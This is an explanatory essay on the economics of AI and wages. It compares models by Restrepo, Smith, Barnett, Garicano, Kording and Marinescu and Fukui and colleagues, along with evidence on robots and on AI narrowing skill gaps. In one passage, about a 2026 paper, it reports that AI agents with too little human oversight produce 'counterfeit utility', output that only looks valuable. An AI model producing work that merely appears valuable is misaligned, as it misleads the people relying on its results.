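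The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could still have good jobs even if AI becomes better than them at everything. In his example, a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's one-hour appointment, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. Using the compute for the appointment would give up $1,000, so it goes to engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

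The example is correct, but it leaves out what happens as compute grows. If firms run out of engineering jobs worth $2,000 and the next best use of a gigaflop pays $900, it becomes profitable to use AI as a doctor. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI, so its opportunity cost keeps rising "without limit". In Restrepo's model, the total value of compute rises without limit, but the value of each unit, on which wages depend, falls and then levels off, unless technology improves. Smith is right that the opportunity cost of compute never reaches zero in such a model, but adding compute does not by itself raise it.

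Smith also suggests that people in a very rich society might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But if $400 of compute provides equally good treatment, they will pay a human doctor $2,000 only if they value the doctor being human.

Comparative advantage does guarantee that trading leaves people no worse off than working alone with the same resources, but that may still leave them with very little. Suppose that machines become ten times better at care plans, so that a machine-hour produces 100 reports or 100 care plans. A care plan is now worth only one report. The person does best to switch to writing reports, and earns one report an hour instead of the equivalent of five. The guarantee still holds, but pay measured in reports has fallen by 80%. An hour's pay now buys a whole care plan, up from half of one, so the loss depends on what the person wants to buy. *On comparative advantage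 and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no economic law ensures as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any given level.

### Competition for land and energy

Even that low floor disappears if people cannot get the resources they need to work alone. Someone who could live by growing food still needs a field, and a data centre may offer the field's owner more for it. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument about the AI-free zone works only if labour and compute are the economy's only scarce resources, since the zone would otherwise have to compete for land with everyone outside it.

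The standard example is horses, which cars displaced even though horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, because the urban land and human care they needed became more valuable in other uses. Smith, who discusses horses at length, stressed in a 2026 repost that the original claim was only that well-paid human work is possible. Such work depends on limits that apply to AI and not to people. A chip shortage is such a limit, but an energy shortage is not, because people need energy too and the owners of AI could outbid them for it. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. These laws might not be necessary, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which could limit AI before energy does.

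Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how a fixed resource pulls wages down. Barnett writes output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where A is now the level of technology, L is labour (including AI that can replace it), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. Take a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94%. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, they fall by only half, and a doubling of A would make up for that. The outcome therefore depends on whether capital and technology can keep up.

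Barnett thinks that productivity growth may offset the effect of scarce land on wages for many years, but not forever. Growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity about 10^129-fold in 30,000 years, which hardly seems physically possible. When growth slows, the shortage of land pushes wages down, as it did for most of history before the Industrial Revolution. In that period, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because starvation reduced the number of workers. Machines that need less energy than a human body would remove that lower limit.

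Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These numbers don't come from a model. The argument from physical limits has little bearing on the next 20 years, so the 20-year guess must depend on AI multiplying much faster than railways and factories did, without enough technical progress to compensate.

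Low wages would not necessarily mean poverty. Restrepo points out that even if land stayed fixed, wages and land rents together would rise, but that would do little for people who own no land. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, through investments and other income. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

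### When compute outruns the supply of problems

The cost of compute protects wages only while compute is scarce. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) argues that whether people become as redundant as horses depends on which the economy runs short of, compute or valuable problems to use it on. The chapter builds on a model from Ide and Talamàs's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*.

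In that model, work consists of solving problems whose difficulty ranges from 0 to 1. A person with knowledge of 0.3 can solve 30% of them, and each solution is worth 1. People who get stuck can ask an expert, but every request takes some of the expert's time. Copies of an AI system, all with the same knowledge, can take either role. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more copies than people can work with, but also more problems than people and copies together can attempt. Some copies therefore work alone, and their output sets the rent, so a copy with knowledge of 0.85 rents for 0.85.

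If knowledge is spread evenly across the population and each request takes half of an expert's working period, the paper's formulas give the following results.

- A novice who knows nothing earns 0.36 before AI and 0.425 after it. Two novices can share one AI expert and will solve 1.7 problems between them. After paying 0.85 for the AI, they have 0.85 to divide.
- A top expert who can solve everything earns 1.58 before AI and 2.00 after it. The expert can support about 13 copies and solve the 15% of problems that each copy fails on.
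- A person who knows exactly as much as the AI earns 1.00 before it and 0.85 after it, because copies are now perfect substitutes.

Total labour income rises, for much the same reason as in Restrepo's model. But a less capable AI can hurt novices too, because it competes with them for routine work and draws the best experts away to support machines. People whose knowledge equals the AI's always lose, and top experts would lose as well if the AI could solve every problem.

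Ide and Talamàs also look at AI that can advise people but cannot do the work itself. This kind of AI is best for the least knowledgeable people because it helps them without competing with them, but it lowers total output because it leaves some compute idle.

When there is more compute than there are problems, some copies have nothing to do, so the rent of a copy falls to zero. The profit goes to whoever controls access to the problems, such as a firm with a list of clients, which can charge 0.85 per problem. If AI can work without people, only those who know more than the AI keep their jobs. But if every job needs a person, human time is the scarce resource, all the income goes to workers, and knowledge makes less difference to pay. Garicano's example is radiology. AI systems were beating radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, but a person still has to take responsibility for each case,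 and radiologists' pay is at a record high.

In Restrepo's model, this kind of glut cannot occur because extra compute always yields some output. The two models therefore differ on whether an economy can run out of valuable work for machines.

Garicano gives a reason why it might not. Firms can create new problems for AI by turning a vague need into a well-defined task, with the right data and a way to check the result, at a cost C. If C is below the value of the AI's work, firms keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again, and a copy rents for 0.85 − C in the example above. Garicano concludes that this prevents wages from collapsing.

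But wages can stay positive and still be very low. The novice earns 0.425 when problems are free. By the same calculation, the novice earns 0.175 if each problem costs 0.50 to prepare and only 0.025 if it costs 0.80. Most of the novice's pay is therefore gone well before C reaches 0.85, the point at which novices lose their jobs.

The shortage of AI chips suggests that the world still has too little compute, but individual trades could run out of problems to solve much sooner than the economy as a whole. For example, the number of tax returns to file each year is limited, however cheap tax advice becomes.

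### Assumptions behind the results

These models mostly disagree because they start from different assumptions.

| Result | What it depends on | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo: machines end up doing all kinds of bottleneck work | Every kind of work has a finite compute cost, and compute grows without limit | Pay for bottlenecks that only people can handle keeps rising |
| Restrepo: wages stay above zero | Extra compute always has a productive use | The cost of replacing people can fall to zero |
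| Restrepo: total wages are at least as high as without AI | Only labour and compute are scarce | Dearer land or energy can reduce wages |
| Smith: people can keep well-paid jobs | Some limits apply to AI and not to people | Machines can outbid people for what both need |
| Barnett: wages eventually fall below subsistence | Land or energy stays fixed, and technical progress runs out | Progress can keep wages up |
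| Ide and Talamàs: total labour income rises | There are more problems than people and AI can attempt | People who know less than the AI lose their jobs |
| Garicano: new tasks keep wages positive | Preparing a task costs less than the AI's work on it is worth | Firms stop creating tasks, and compute becomes free |

Most of these results also assume competitive markets in which people move easily between jobs. Smith worries that people don't move that easily. If AI took over medicine for ten years and rising compute costs then made human doctors worth hiring again, there might be no medical schools left to train them.

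*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) challenges another of Restrepo's assumptions, that machines can work without human guidance. It argues that AI agents with too little human oversight produce "counterfeit utility", output that only looks valuable, and that people are still essential for setting goals, checking results and accepting liability. If so, checking would be, in Restrepo's terms, a bottleneck with an infinite α. Pay for checking would keep rising as compute grew, like the negotiators' pay in the first three rows of the earlier table, until machines could reliably check their own work.

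## How cheap thinking can raise the pay of other work

Machine cognition lowers the pay of people whose work it replaces, but most products need more than thought. A house needs both a design and bricklayers. If designs cost almost nothing, more people can afford to build, and bricklayers can charge more because their number hasn't grown. The size of this effect depends on how easily extra thinking can replace physical work, and how long it lasts depends on how long physical work needs people.

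### The price of thought relative to physical work

Suppose that output comes from cognition, I, and physical work, P, with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, between them. The price of cognition relative to that of physical work is then

(a ÷ (1 − a)) × (I ÷ P)^(−1/σ),

where a is the weight of cognition in production. Multiplying this by I ÷ P gives spending on cognition relative to spending on physical work.

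Suppose cognition becomes ten times as plentiful while the amount of physical work stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the price of cognition relative to physical work falls 100-fold, and relative spending on it falls to a tenth of its earlier level. If σ is 2, the relative price falls only about 3.2-fold, and relative spending rises about 3.2-fold.

The table shows what this does to pay when the two inputs have equal weight and there is one unit of physical work.

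| Amount of cognition | Output (σ = 0.5) | Pay for physical work (σ = 0.5) | Output (σ = 2) | Pay for physical work (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 4.33 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 30.3 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 266 | 8.16 |

Physical workers gain in both cases. When thinking is a poor substitute for physical work, their pay more than triples at the first step and they receive 91% of output, but their pay never rises above 2. When it is a good substitute, their pay rises more slowly at first and has no upper limit, while their share of output shrinks to 3%.

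These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. In practice, some people who used to do mental work would look for physical work, which would lower its pay.

### Baumol's cost disease

A job can pay more over time even if the people in it never become more productive. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen illustrated this in the 1960s with a string quartet, which still takes four people as long to play as it did in the composer's day. Yet musicians' pay has risen many times over, because orchestras would otherwise lose them to other employers.

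Suppose a factory worker makes 10 toys an hour, a barber gives two haircuts an hour, and both earn £20 an hour. A toy then costs £2 in wages and a haircut £10. If better machines double the factory worker's output and pay, barbers will leave for the factory unless they also earn about £40. A toy still costs £2, but a haircut now costs about £20, because the barber earns more for the same two haircuts an hour. This rise in the relative cost of services is called Baumol's cost disease.

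The barber in the example gets a raise because the factory competes to hire barbers. Cheap machine cognition will not raise barbers' pay in this way if it expands without creating jobs, because no rival employer will bid up their wages. Former office workers may also start cutting hair. Barbers then gain only if demand for haircuts grows, either because haircuts complement whatever has become cheap or because richer customers spend more on them.

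### Intelligence saturation

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings working paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025), models both the rising value of physical work and displaced thinkers moving into it. It divides the economy into intelligence work, which people could do remotely, and physical work, which requires someone to be there. Physical work therefore includes surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching, even though these also take thought. Workers and equipment make the physical product, workers and AI make the intelligence product, and the economy needs both.

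"Intelligence saturation" is the idea that better thinking can only raise output to the most that a given amount of physical labour and equipment can produce. For example, AI could improve lesson plans, but somebody still has to teach the class, and pupils learned less when schools closed during the pandemic.

In the model, automation means that AI takes over more of the intelligence tasks. Workers then move into physical jobs until both sectors pay the same. In the baseline version, the effect on wages is

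% change in wages = (% change in output − % change in the physical share of the workforce) ÷ σ,

for small changes, with σ = 0.6. If a step in automation raises output by 3% and the physical share of the workforce by 2%, wages rise by 1.7%. If the physical share rises by 5% instead, wages fall by 3.3%.

Solving the paper's equations with its baseline numbers gives the following path.

| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage | Labour share |
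|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 86% |
| 20% | 53% | 2.60 | 0.86 | 33% |
| 50% | 71% | 3.49 | 0.85 | 24% |
| 80% | 87% | 4.07 | 0.79 | 19% |
| 100% | 100% | 4.36 | 0.70 | 16% |

Wages rise by about a third, peaking when AI does roughly a third of the intelligence tasks, and then lose most of that gain. At first, the extra output outweighs the effect of crowding in physical jobs. Later, each newly automated task adds less output, while workers keep moving into physical jobs and sharing the same equipment.

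The early rise depends heavily on the model's assumption that there is initially a stock of AI nine times the size of the workforce, all of it idle until AI can do its first tasks. This is why output more than triples by the time AI does a fifth of all tasks. No comparable rise in output has happened so far. Kording and Marinescu cite an American survey from late 2024 in which generative AI saved workers an average of 1.4% of their time, including those who did not use it.

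The later fall is also sensitive to the settings. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the baseline weights to illustrate a rise followed by a fall, and changing the parameters changes the path:

- If physical work has a weight of 0.35 in the economy instead of 0.2, wages rise all the way to full automation.
- If the elasticity between the two sectors is 0.5, wages end up above their starting level. If it is 0.9, they end up far below it, although output is higher. Video calls that can replace visits are therefore good for output and bad for the wages of people who make visits.
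- If one intelligence task is a poor substitute for another, wages climb higher and then fall further, to the same final level.
- Doubling the stock of physical equipment raises the peak, because newcomers to physical work have more to work with.

The amount of AI matters most. The table holds it fixed, but in two further simulations it doubles every six months or every two years, respectively, while AI takes over all intelligence work within five years. Wages don't fall in either simulation. If the elasticity between the sectors is instead 1.33 and AI doubles every two years, wages fall for a time, but they grow again without limit after full automation.

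If machines still could not do physical work, the paper's formulas imply that, with the baseline elasticity, ten times as much AI after full automation would raise the wage from 0.70 to 2.6, and a hundred times as much would raise it to 4.1. The wage could not rise above 4.8, about seven times its level when automation was first complete.

This argument depends on thinking and physical work being complements. Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between them, so Kording and Marinescu borrow the figure for capital and labour in American manufacturing. Their plainest argument is Kording's remark to Penn Today that "we kind of need actual stuff", and their other evidence is mostly indirect. They point out that information technology, at its height, added at most one percentage point a year to growth, although computing became vastly cheaper. They also cite a famous study of gifted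 children that rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low, but this is better evidence about IQ tests than about the value of machine cognition to an economy.

With the model's baseline elasticities, automation can lower wages only if it raises the share of workers in physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu read early US data as showing that this share was stable or falling, which would mean automation was still raising wages.

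### When workers cannot change jobs

In Kording and Marinescu's model, any worker can do any job and everyone earns the same wage. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, instead put workers in three fixed groups. Translators and routine coders compete directly with AI, while machine-learning engineers help build it. Nurses and managers do neither, but their work becomes more valuable when AI makes the rest of production cheaper.

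As AI improves, translators' pay falls, nurses' pay rises in proportion to GDP, and engineers' pay rises faster than GDP. Nurses' pay matches GDP growth exactly because the elasticity is 1, which keeps each group of tasks at a constant share of spending. If GDP doubles and the number of nurses stays the same, each nurse earns twice as much.

But the nurses' gain also depends on translators being unable to become nurses. If they could, the two wages would move towards each other, as in Kording and Marinescu's model. Real labour markets fall between these two cases, since nursing takes years of training while warehouse work takes days. Displaced office workers can move most quickly into the physical jobs that are easiest to enter, but crowding is also most likely to lower pay in those jobs.

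### Rising wages with a falling labour share

In the baseline path above, labour share drops from 86% to 33% while wages rise by a third, and then both fall. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, explain why wages can rise or fall as labour share declines. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour share. Automation reduces the share but increases output per worker, which pushes wages in the opposite direction. If the share falls from 60% to 55%, wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 9%.

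Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Automation that lowers the labour share raises wages when the share is above that level and reduces them when it is below.

They estimate that a lower labour share would still raise wages in all twelve rich countries they study. In the United States, a 1% fall in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

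The theorem is sound, but these estimates are fragile because they depend on the unit used for capital, which can't affect whether automation helps workers. In the simplest version of the formula, with technology held fixed, output per hour is capital per hour raised to the power of capital's share. With $200 of capital for each hour of work, an increase in capital's share from 40% to 41% raises output by 5.4%. If we count the same capital in thousands of dollars, the 200 becomes 0.2, and the same change in share lowers output by 1.6%.

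Autor and Kausik caution that a higher average wage can hide losses for particular workers. They also note that wages fall if labour's share of income shrinks because firms gain market power, with no improvement in technology.

### Moravec's paradox

The case for physical work assumes that machines will take longer to learn it than to learn office work. The usual reason given is Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks that are easy for people are hard for computers, and the reverse. Computers could play good chess long before robots could clear a table. He argued that evolution had refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, but had had very little time to refine abstract reasoning. Our brains are so good at picking up a cup that we do not notice how difficult it is.

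Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, applies this to Restrepo's model, in which machines eventually share all the essential work and labour's share of output tends to zero. Bara gets a different result by allowing the cost of automating some essential physical work to be infinite. Labour then keeps a fixed share of output permanently if the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is 1. Bara presents separate automation costs for cognitive and physical work as the new element, but Restrepo's model already lets costs differ between kinds of work.

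Bara illustrates the case of high but finite costs with an economy that gives equal weight to the two kinds of work:

1. Matching an hour of human work takes 10^14 computer operations if the work is cognitive and 10^21 if it is physical.
2. People supply 10^9 hours of work a year, so replacing them takes 10^23 operations a year in cognitive work and 10^30 in physical work.
3. Computers start with 10^22 operations a year, and their capacity grows by about 22% a year.
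4. Cognitive work is therefore fully automatable after 11.5 years, and physical work after 92.1 years.

In between, labour receives half of output, and wages rise by about 10% a year because output grows with compute. Anyone who retrained for physical work in time could have eighty years of rising pay.

The dates themselves mean very little. Epoch AI estimates that raw computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, which would bring them forward to about 2.4 and 19 years. The units also seem to be wrong. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI capacity at 10^22 operations a second, but the example uses 10^22 a year. With the figure per second, the example's computers could already replace all the cognitive workers, and could replace the physical ones in under six years. But 10^9 hours is the work of only about 500,000 full-time employees, and a realistic workforce would push the dates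 back again. The example does show that the protection for physical workers lasts as long as the gap in costs, and that exponential growth can close even a ten-million-fold gap within a working life.

### Robots in late 2026

Robots are therefore the weak point of the argument. Kording and Marinescu assume that robots will stay too expensive to replace people on a large scale, because the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000.

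Factories were using 5 million robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. But most of them repeat fixed movements in places built around them, and they cannot do the job of a plumber or a carer.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed how far robots could do 14 tasks on their own as of February 2026. They judged only two to be in full commercial use: picking varied items in warehouses and inspecting things underwater. Food delivery and carrying passengers around buildings were in pilot use. Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom and sorting parcels worked in the laboratory. The other seven tasks, which included cleaning a kitchen and connecting cables inside a computer, were further off. No general-purpose robot had cooked a pasta dish, and none had assembled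 flat-pack furniture on its own. The main obstacle was coping with unfamiliar objects and places.

Progress on that obstacle came within months. In September the robot maker Figure sent humanoids into 30 homes they had never entered, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Figure ran the test itself, but under strict rules: the robots got no credit for partial success and failed any trial in which a person had to step in for safety, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技. However, the robots had already practised the same three chores elsewhere.

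General-purpose language models have also become good at controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two of them, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, above every system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August, then to 43% three months later. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it gains from interest in the field, but it also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

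Kording and Marinescu treat intelligence and physical work as separate sectors, with fast progress in the first and slow progress in the second. But if the models that write reports can also steer robots, the same progress in machine intelligence that raises physical workers' pay also makes their work easier to automate.

Cost may not hold robots back for long once they are reliable. Rivière and Denain list one humanoid at $20,000 and another at $130,000, and note that a robot can work 20 hours a day but is typically three to ten times slower than a person. If a robot lasts three years and works at a quarter of human speed, matching an hour of human work costs about $3.65 with the cheaper robot and $24 with the more expensive one, before electricity, repairs and supervision. By the logic of Restrepo's model, costs like these would cap pay for work that robots did well. At a 56% success rate,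 though, a person still has to be available to finish the work when the robot fails.

Robots also take time to build, whereas a company can copy software immediately. Humanoid makers shipped just over 38,000 units in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research (cited in HumanoidMegaHub, *The global humanoid robot index*). Tesla has started making its Optimus humanoid but may not ship any to customers until 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*). At this scale, robots will not replace most physical workers in the next few years, even if they keep improving quickly.

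Kording and Marinescu reply that if robots take over physical work, we can rename the two sectors the "machine domain" and the "human domain", and the model will still apply. That is true as long as some work stays human. But a smaller human domain has less weight in the economy, which in their simulations makes wages fall further as automation nears completion. Complementarity can make the remaining human work very valuable, but everyone who needs a job then has to find one in that smaller domain.

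## How machines can make skilled workers interchangeable

Even when people still do a job, machines can lower its pay by making it matter less who does it. Economists call this the commoditisation of labour, and the idea is old. Adam Smith admired a pin factory that greatly increased its output by splitting the work into eighteen simple operations. Karl Marx objected that once anyone can do a job, the worker faces competition from all sides.

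In *The Commoditization of Labor*, Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026) combine both effects in one model, with examples from fast food, warehouses and call centres. Warehouse workers who once had to remember where everything was now follow a handheld device, and call-centre staff who used to need to know the products now read answers from a screen. Steinsson, who worked at McDonald's in the 1990s, recalls that adding the salt was the only step in making a hamburger that took any judgement.

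### Know-how and standardised tasks

In the model, every job consists of many tasks, and a person has to be there for all of them. In some tasks the worker's know-how determines the result, as when a barista makes coffee by hand. In standardised tasks the firm's technology determines it, as when the barista presses a button on a machine. The output of a job is

z^s × ω^(1−s),

where s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardised, z is the quality of its technology and ω is the worker's know-how.

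Suppose one worker has twice as much know-how as another. If the firm has standardised nothing (s = 0), the better worker produces 100% more. The difference shrinks to 41% at s = 0.5 and to 7% at s = 0.9. At 7%, the firm has little reason to be choosy about whom it hires.

In this model, know-how means only how well a worker suits a particular job. All workers start out the same, and a worker and a firm do not learn how good the match is until they meet. The model therefore does not directly describe a programmer whose skill is valuable everywhere, although under the formula that programmer's advantage would shrink in the same way.

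### Why pay can fall without automation

Hiring takes time in this model, and jobs are durable. A firm that has built a restaurant still has the restaurant when the cook leaves, so an unfilled job is worth something to it. Both sides therefore have a fallback. The worker can look for another job, and the firm can wait for another applicant. They divide whatever is left after the two fallbacks:

average wage = worker's fallback + η × (output per worker − worker's fallback − firm's fallback).

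Standardisation raises the firm's fallback, because a firm that can use almost anyone will soon find a replacement. Under the paper's assumptions about how know-how varies, the amount left to divide between the firm and its workers equals output multiplied by (1 − s) ÷ β, where a higher β means that outstanding matches are rarer. Workers' share of that amount, η, is 0.5 in the paper's main calculation.

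The table shows how this affects a day's pay. The amounts in pounds are invented, but the values of s, η and β (0.67) and the 25% rise in output are close to the paper's results for very large American firms.

| | Before (s = 0.5) | After (s = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | £200 | £250 |
| Worker's fallback | £30 | £30 |
| Firm's fallback | £21 | £82 |
| Left to divide | £149 | £138 |
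| Wage | £105 | £99 |

The worker produces a quarter more and earns about 5% less, although no machine has taken over the job.

This could not happen in a perfectly competitive labour market. Employers would hire instantly, and new firms would open jobs as long as a job was worth more than it cost to create. Unfilled jobs would then earn their owners nothing extra, and competition for workers would push pay up to what each worker adds. The six coders in the DeepMind model were just as interchangeable as these workers, but they earned well because employers had to compete for them.

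The result also depends on jobs continuing to exist while unfilled. Fukui and colleagues try a version of the model in which unfilled jobs disappear at once, leaving firms with no fallback. Wages still fall as firms standardise, but only because firms accept worse matches and produce less, and workers' share of output rises. Kim (2026), in *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, points out that replacing people may stay costly in practice and that standardised firms may lose workers more often. The model leaves out this higher turnover because nobody in it quits for a better job.

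If all firms are alike and all of them standardise, workers' share of output does not change. McDonald's can threaten to replace its staff, but the staff can threaten to leave for Burger King, which can now use them just as easily. The share falls when the firms with the best technology standardise more than the rest, and these firms also gain the most from it. The lower-paid jobs are easier to find, which partly compensates workers.

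By contrast, better technology (a higher z) raises pay if s stays the same. A firm with better technology loses more when a job is unfilled, so it offers higher wages to fill the job faster. An AI tool that improves everyone's work therefore does not have to reduce anyone's pay. In this model, tools can reduce pay when they make the result depend less on who uses them.

### Evidence from large firms

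Fukui and colleagues examined whether the mechanism could matter in practice by fitting the model to American firms in 1980 and then letting firms pay to standardise more tasks. They set the cost of standardising so that firms with at least 10,000 employees increase their share of employment by 4.3 percentage points, as they did between 1980 and 2023. In the model, output per worker at these firms rises by more than 25%, pay falls by about 8%, and the cost of hiring someone falls by nearly 40%.

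The model also reproduces a decline in the wage premium at large firms, which it was not adjusted to match. In the 1980s the largest firms paid almost 60% more than the smallest, but by the 2010s they paid only about 20% more. In the model, this premium falls from over 50% to about 30%. A rival explanation for the growth of giant firms is that the best firms have pulled further ahead in productivity, but in the same model that would have made the premium larger.

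The direct evidence is thinner. In surveys by an association of human-resources professionals, firms with more than 5,000 employees spent about a third as much per hire as firms with fewer than 100. This fits the model, but the surveys covered only members who chose to reply. Kim notes that nobody has shown a rise in standardisation, and that closer monitoring or better perks could also have reduced the premium. The evidence covers four decades in which the changes were most visible in low-wage services, and none of it concerns AI, so it shows at most that technology can have this effect on pay.

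### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Pay can also fall because a job becomes open to more people, even if employers have no special power over wages. This is the main idea of Autor and Thompson's expertise framework, which assumes that people can do any task up to their level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over.

If a machine takes over an occupation's hardest tasks, less expert people can do the remaining work, so more of them enter, employment grows and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks instead, pay rises and fewer people can enter. This second effect is less obvious because the hard tasks were already part of the job. Autor and Thompson attribute it to workers spending more of their time on expert work, which fewer people are qualified to do.

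Their main example is a pair of office jobs that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Filing, arithmetic, basic bookkeeping | Tracking stock, computing prices |
| Work that remained | Solving problems, complex reconciliation | Counting and stocking |
| Employment | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
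| Average real hourly pay | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more. A forecast based only on how much of each job computers could do would not have predicted this reversal, because both jobs involved many routine tasks.

To test whether the pattern is general, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of tasks from 1977 and 2018 for 303 American occupations. They counted a task as expert if its description uses uncommon words that mostly occur in a single field, such as plumbing or ornithology. Occupations that score one standard deviation higher on expertise pay 16% to 31% more, even among people with similar education, according to their summary. When an occupation's score rises by one standard deviation, its pay rises by 18% and its employment tends to fall.

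Occupations that gain tasks tend to gain both jobs and pay. This helps to distinguish the effect of adding tasks, which raises demand for workers, from the effect of changing the expertise required, which alters how many people can do the work.

The evidence covers many occupations over a long period, but it does not show why employment fell where expertise rose. Autor and Thompson concede that accounting clerks may have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. Average pay can also rise when the least skilled clerks leave, even if those who stay get no raise.

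The inventory clerks fit both theories of falling pay. Handheld scanners let more people do the work, as Autor and Thompson emphasise, and made each worker easier to replace, as Fukui and colleagues would expect. The theories differ on what would protect pay. More competition between employers would help if pay is falling because firms can easily replace people, but it would not make a common skill scarce again.

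Under this framework, AI should affect people in the same profession differently. Autor and Thompson expect senior software engineers' pay to rise because they lose routine coding and keep design. They expect starting pay for junior engineers to fall, and people without deep technical skills to enter the field, because writing working code was most of what junior engineers had to offer. Doctors' pay may fall if AI makes diagnosis easy, while nurse practitioners may earn more by taking on work that only doctors are now allowed to do.

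Machines can also make workers less interchangeable. Amazon's inventory systems took most of the thinking out of warehouse work, but its robots may now take over the simple physical tasks and leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs. In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) describe the general outcome as depending on whether higher productivity raises an occupation's pay more than lost scarcity lowers it.

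### Experiments on the gap between workers

If AI standardises work, the gap between strong and weak workers should shrink when they use it. Most of the early experiments found this. They tested tools from 2023 or before, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarise the best-known ones:

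- Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to some of 444 professionals doing writing tasks. It made them faster and their writing better, and the weakest writers gained most.
- Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%.
- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, by 30% to 34% among the less skilled, and by little among the most experienced.

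The customer-support case is close to the model of Fukui and colleagues. *Verified, not generated* (2026) explains that the assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents. The firm's technology therefore supplied know-how that each agent previously had to acquire.

These studies compared people within one occupation, whom employers had already selected for similar abilities. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education, for an experiment that ran from September to November 2025. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

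Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. With AI, both groups did much better, and the gap was only 0.14, about three quarters smaller. If we treat the scores as the logarithm of output, which is only a rough comparison, the formula predicts this reduction when s rises from 0 to 0.75.

Everyone then answered further questions about the problem without using AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had not simply let it do the work. But they scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than more educated people who had also used it. AI had therefore narrowed the gap in what people could produce with it more than the gap in what they could do alone.

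The task took about twenty minutes and needed no knowledge of a particular firm or trade, so the result does not show whether AI would help as much when someone had to work out which problem was worth solving. The result also concerns performance, and how much schooling raises pay across the economy depends on much else.

Experience seems to lose some of its value in the same way. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), participants prepared for a negotiation either by only reading the case or by using one of three AI tools. Without AI, people who had negotiated before prepared better than those who hadn't, but experience made no detectable difference among those who used AI. The result was exploratory, and the study did not specifically recruit professional negotiators.

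### When AI widens the gap

Other studies find that better workers gain more from AI. Cruces and colleagues cite data on more than 160,000 software developers showing that the benefits went mainly to experienced ones. They also cite an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice helped those who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people studied a technical subject with or without AI. Skill at questioning the AI and checking its answers predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People without that skill gained little or did worse.

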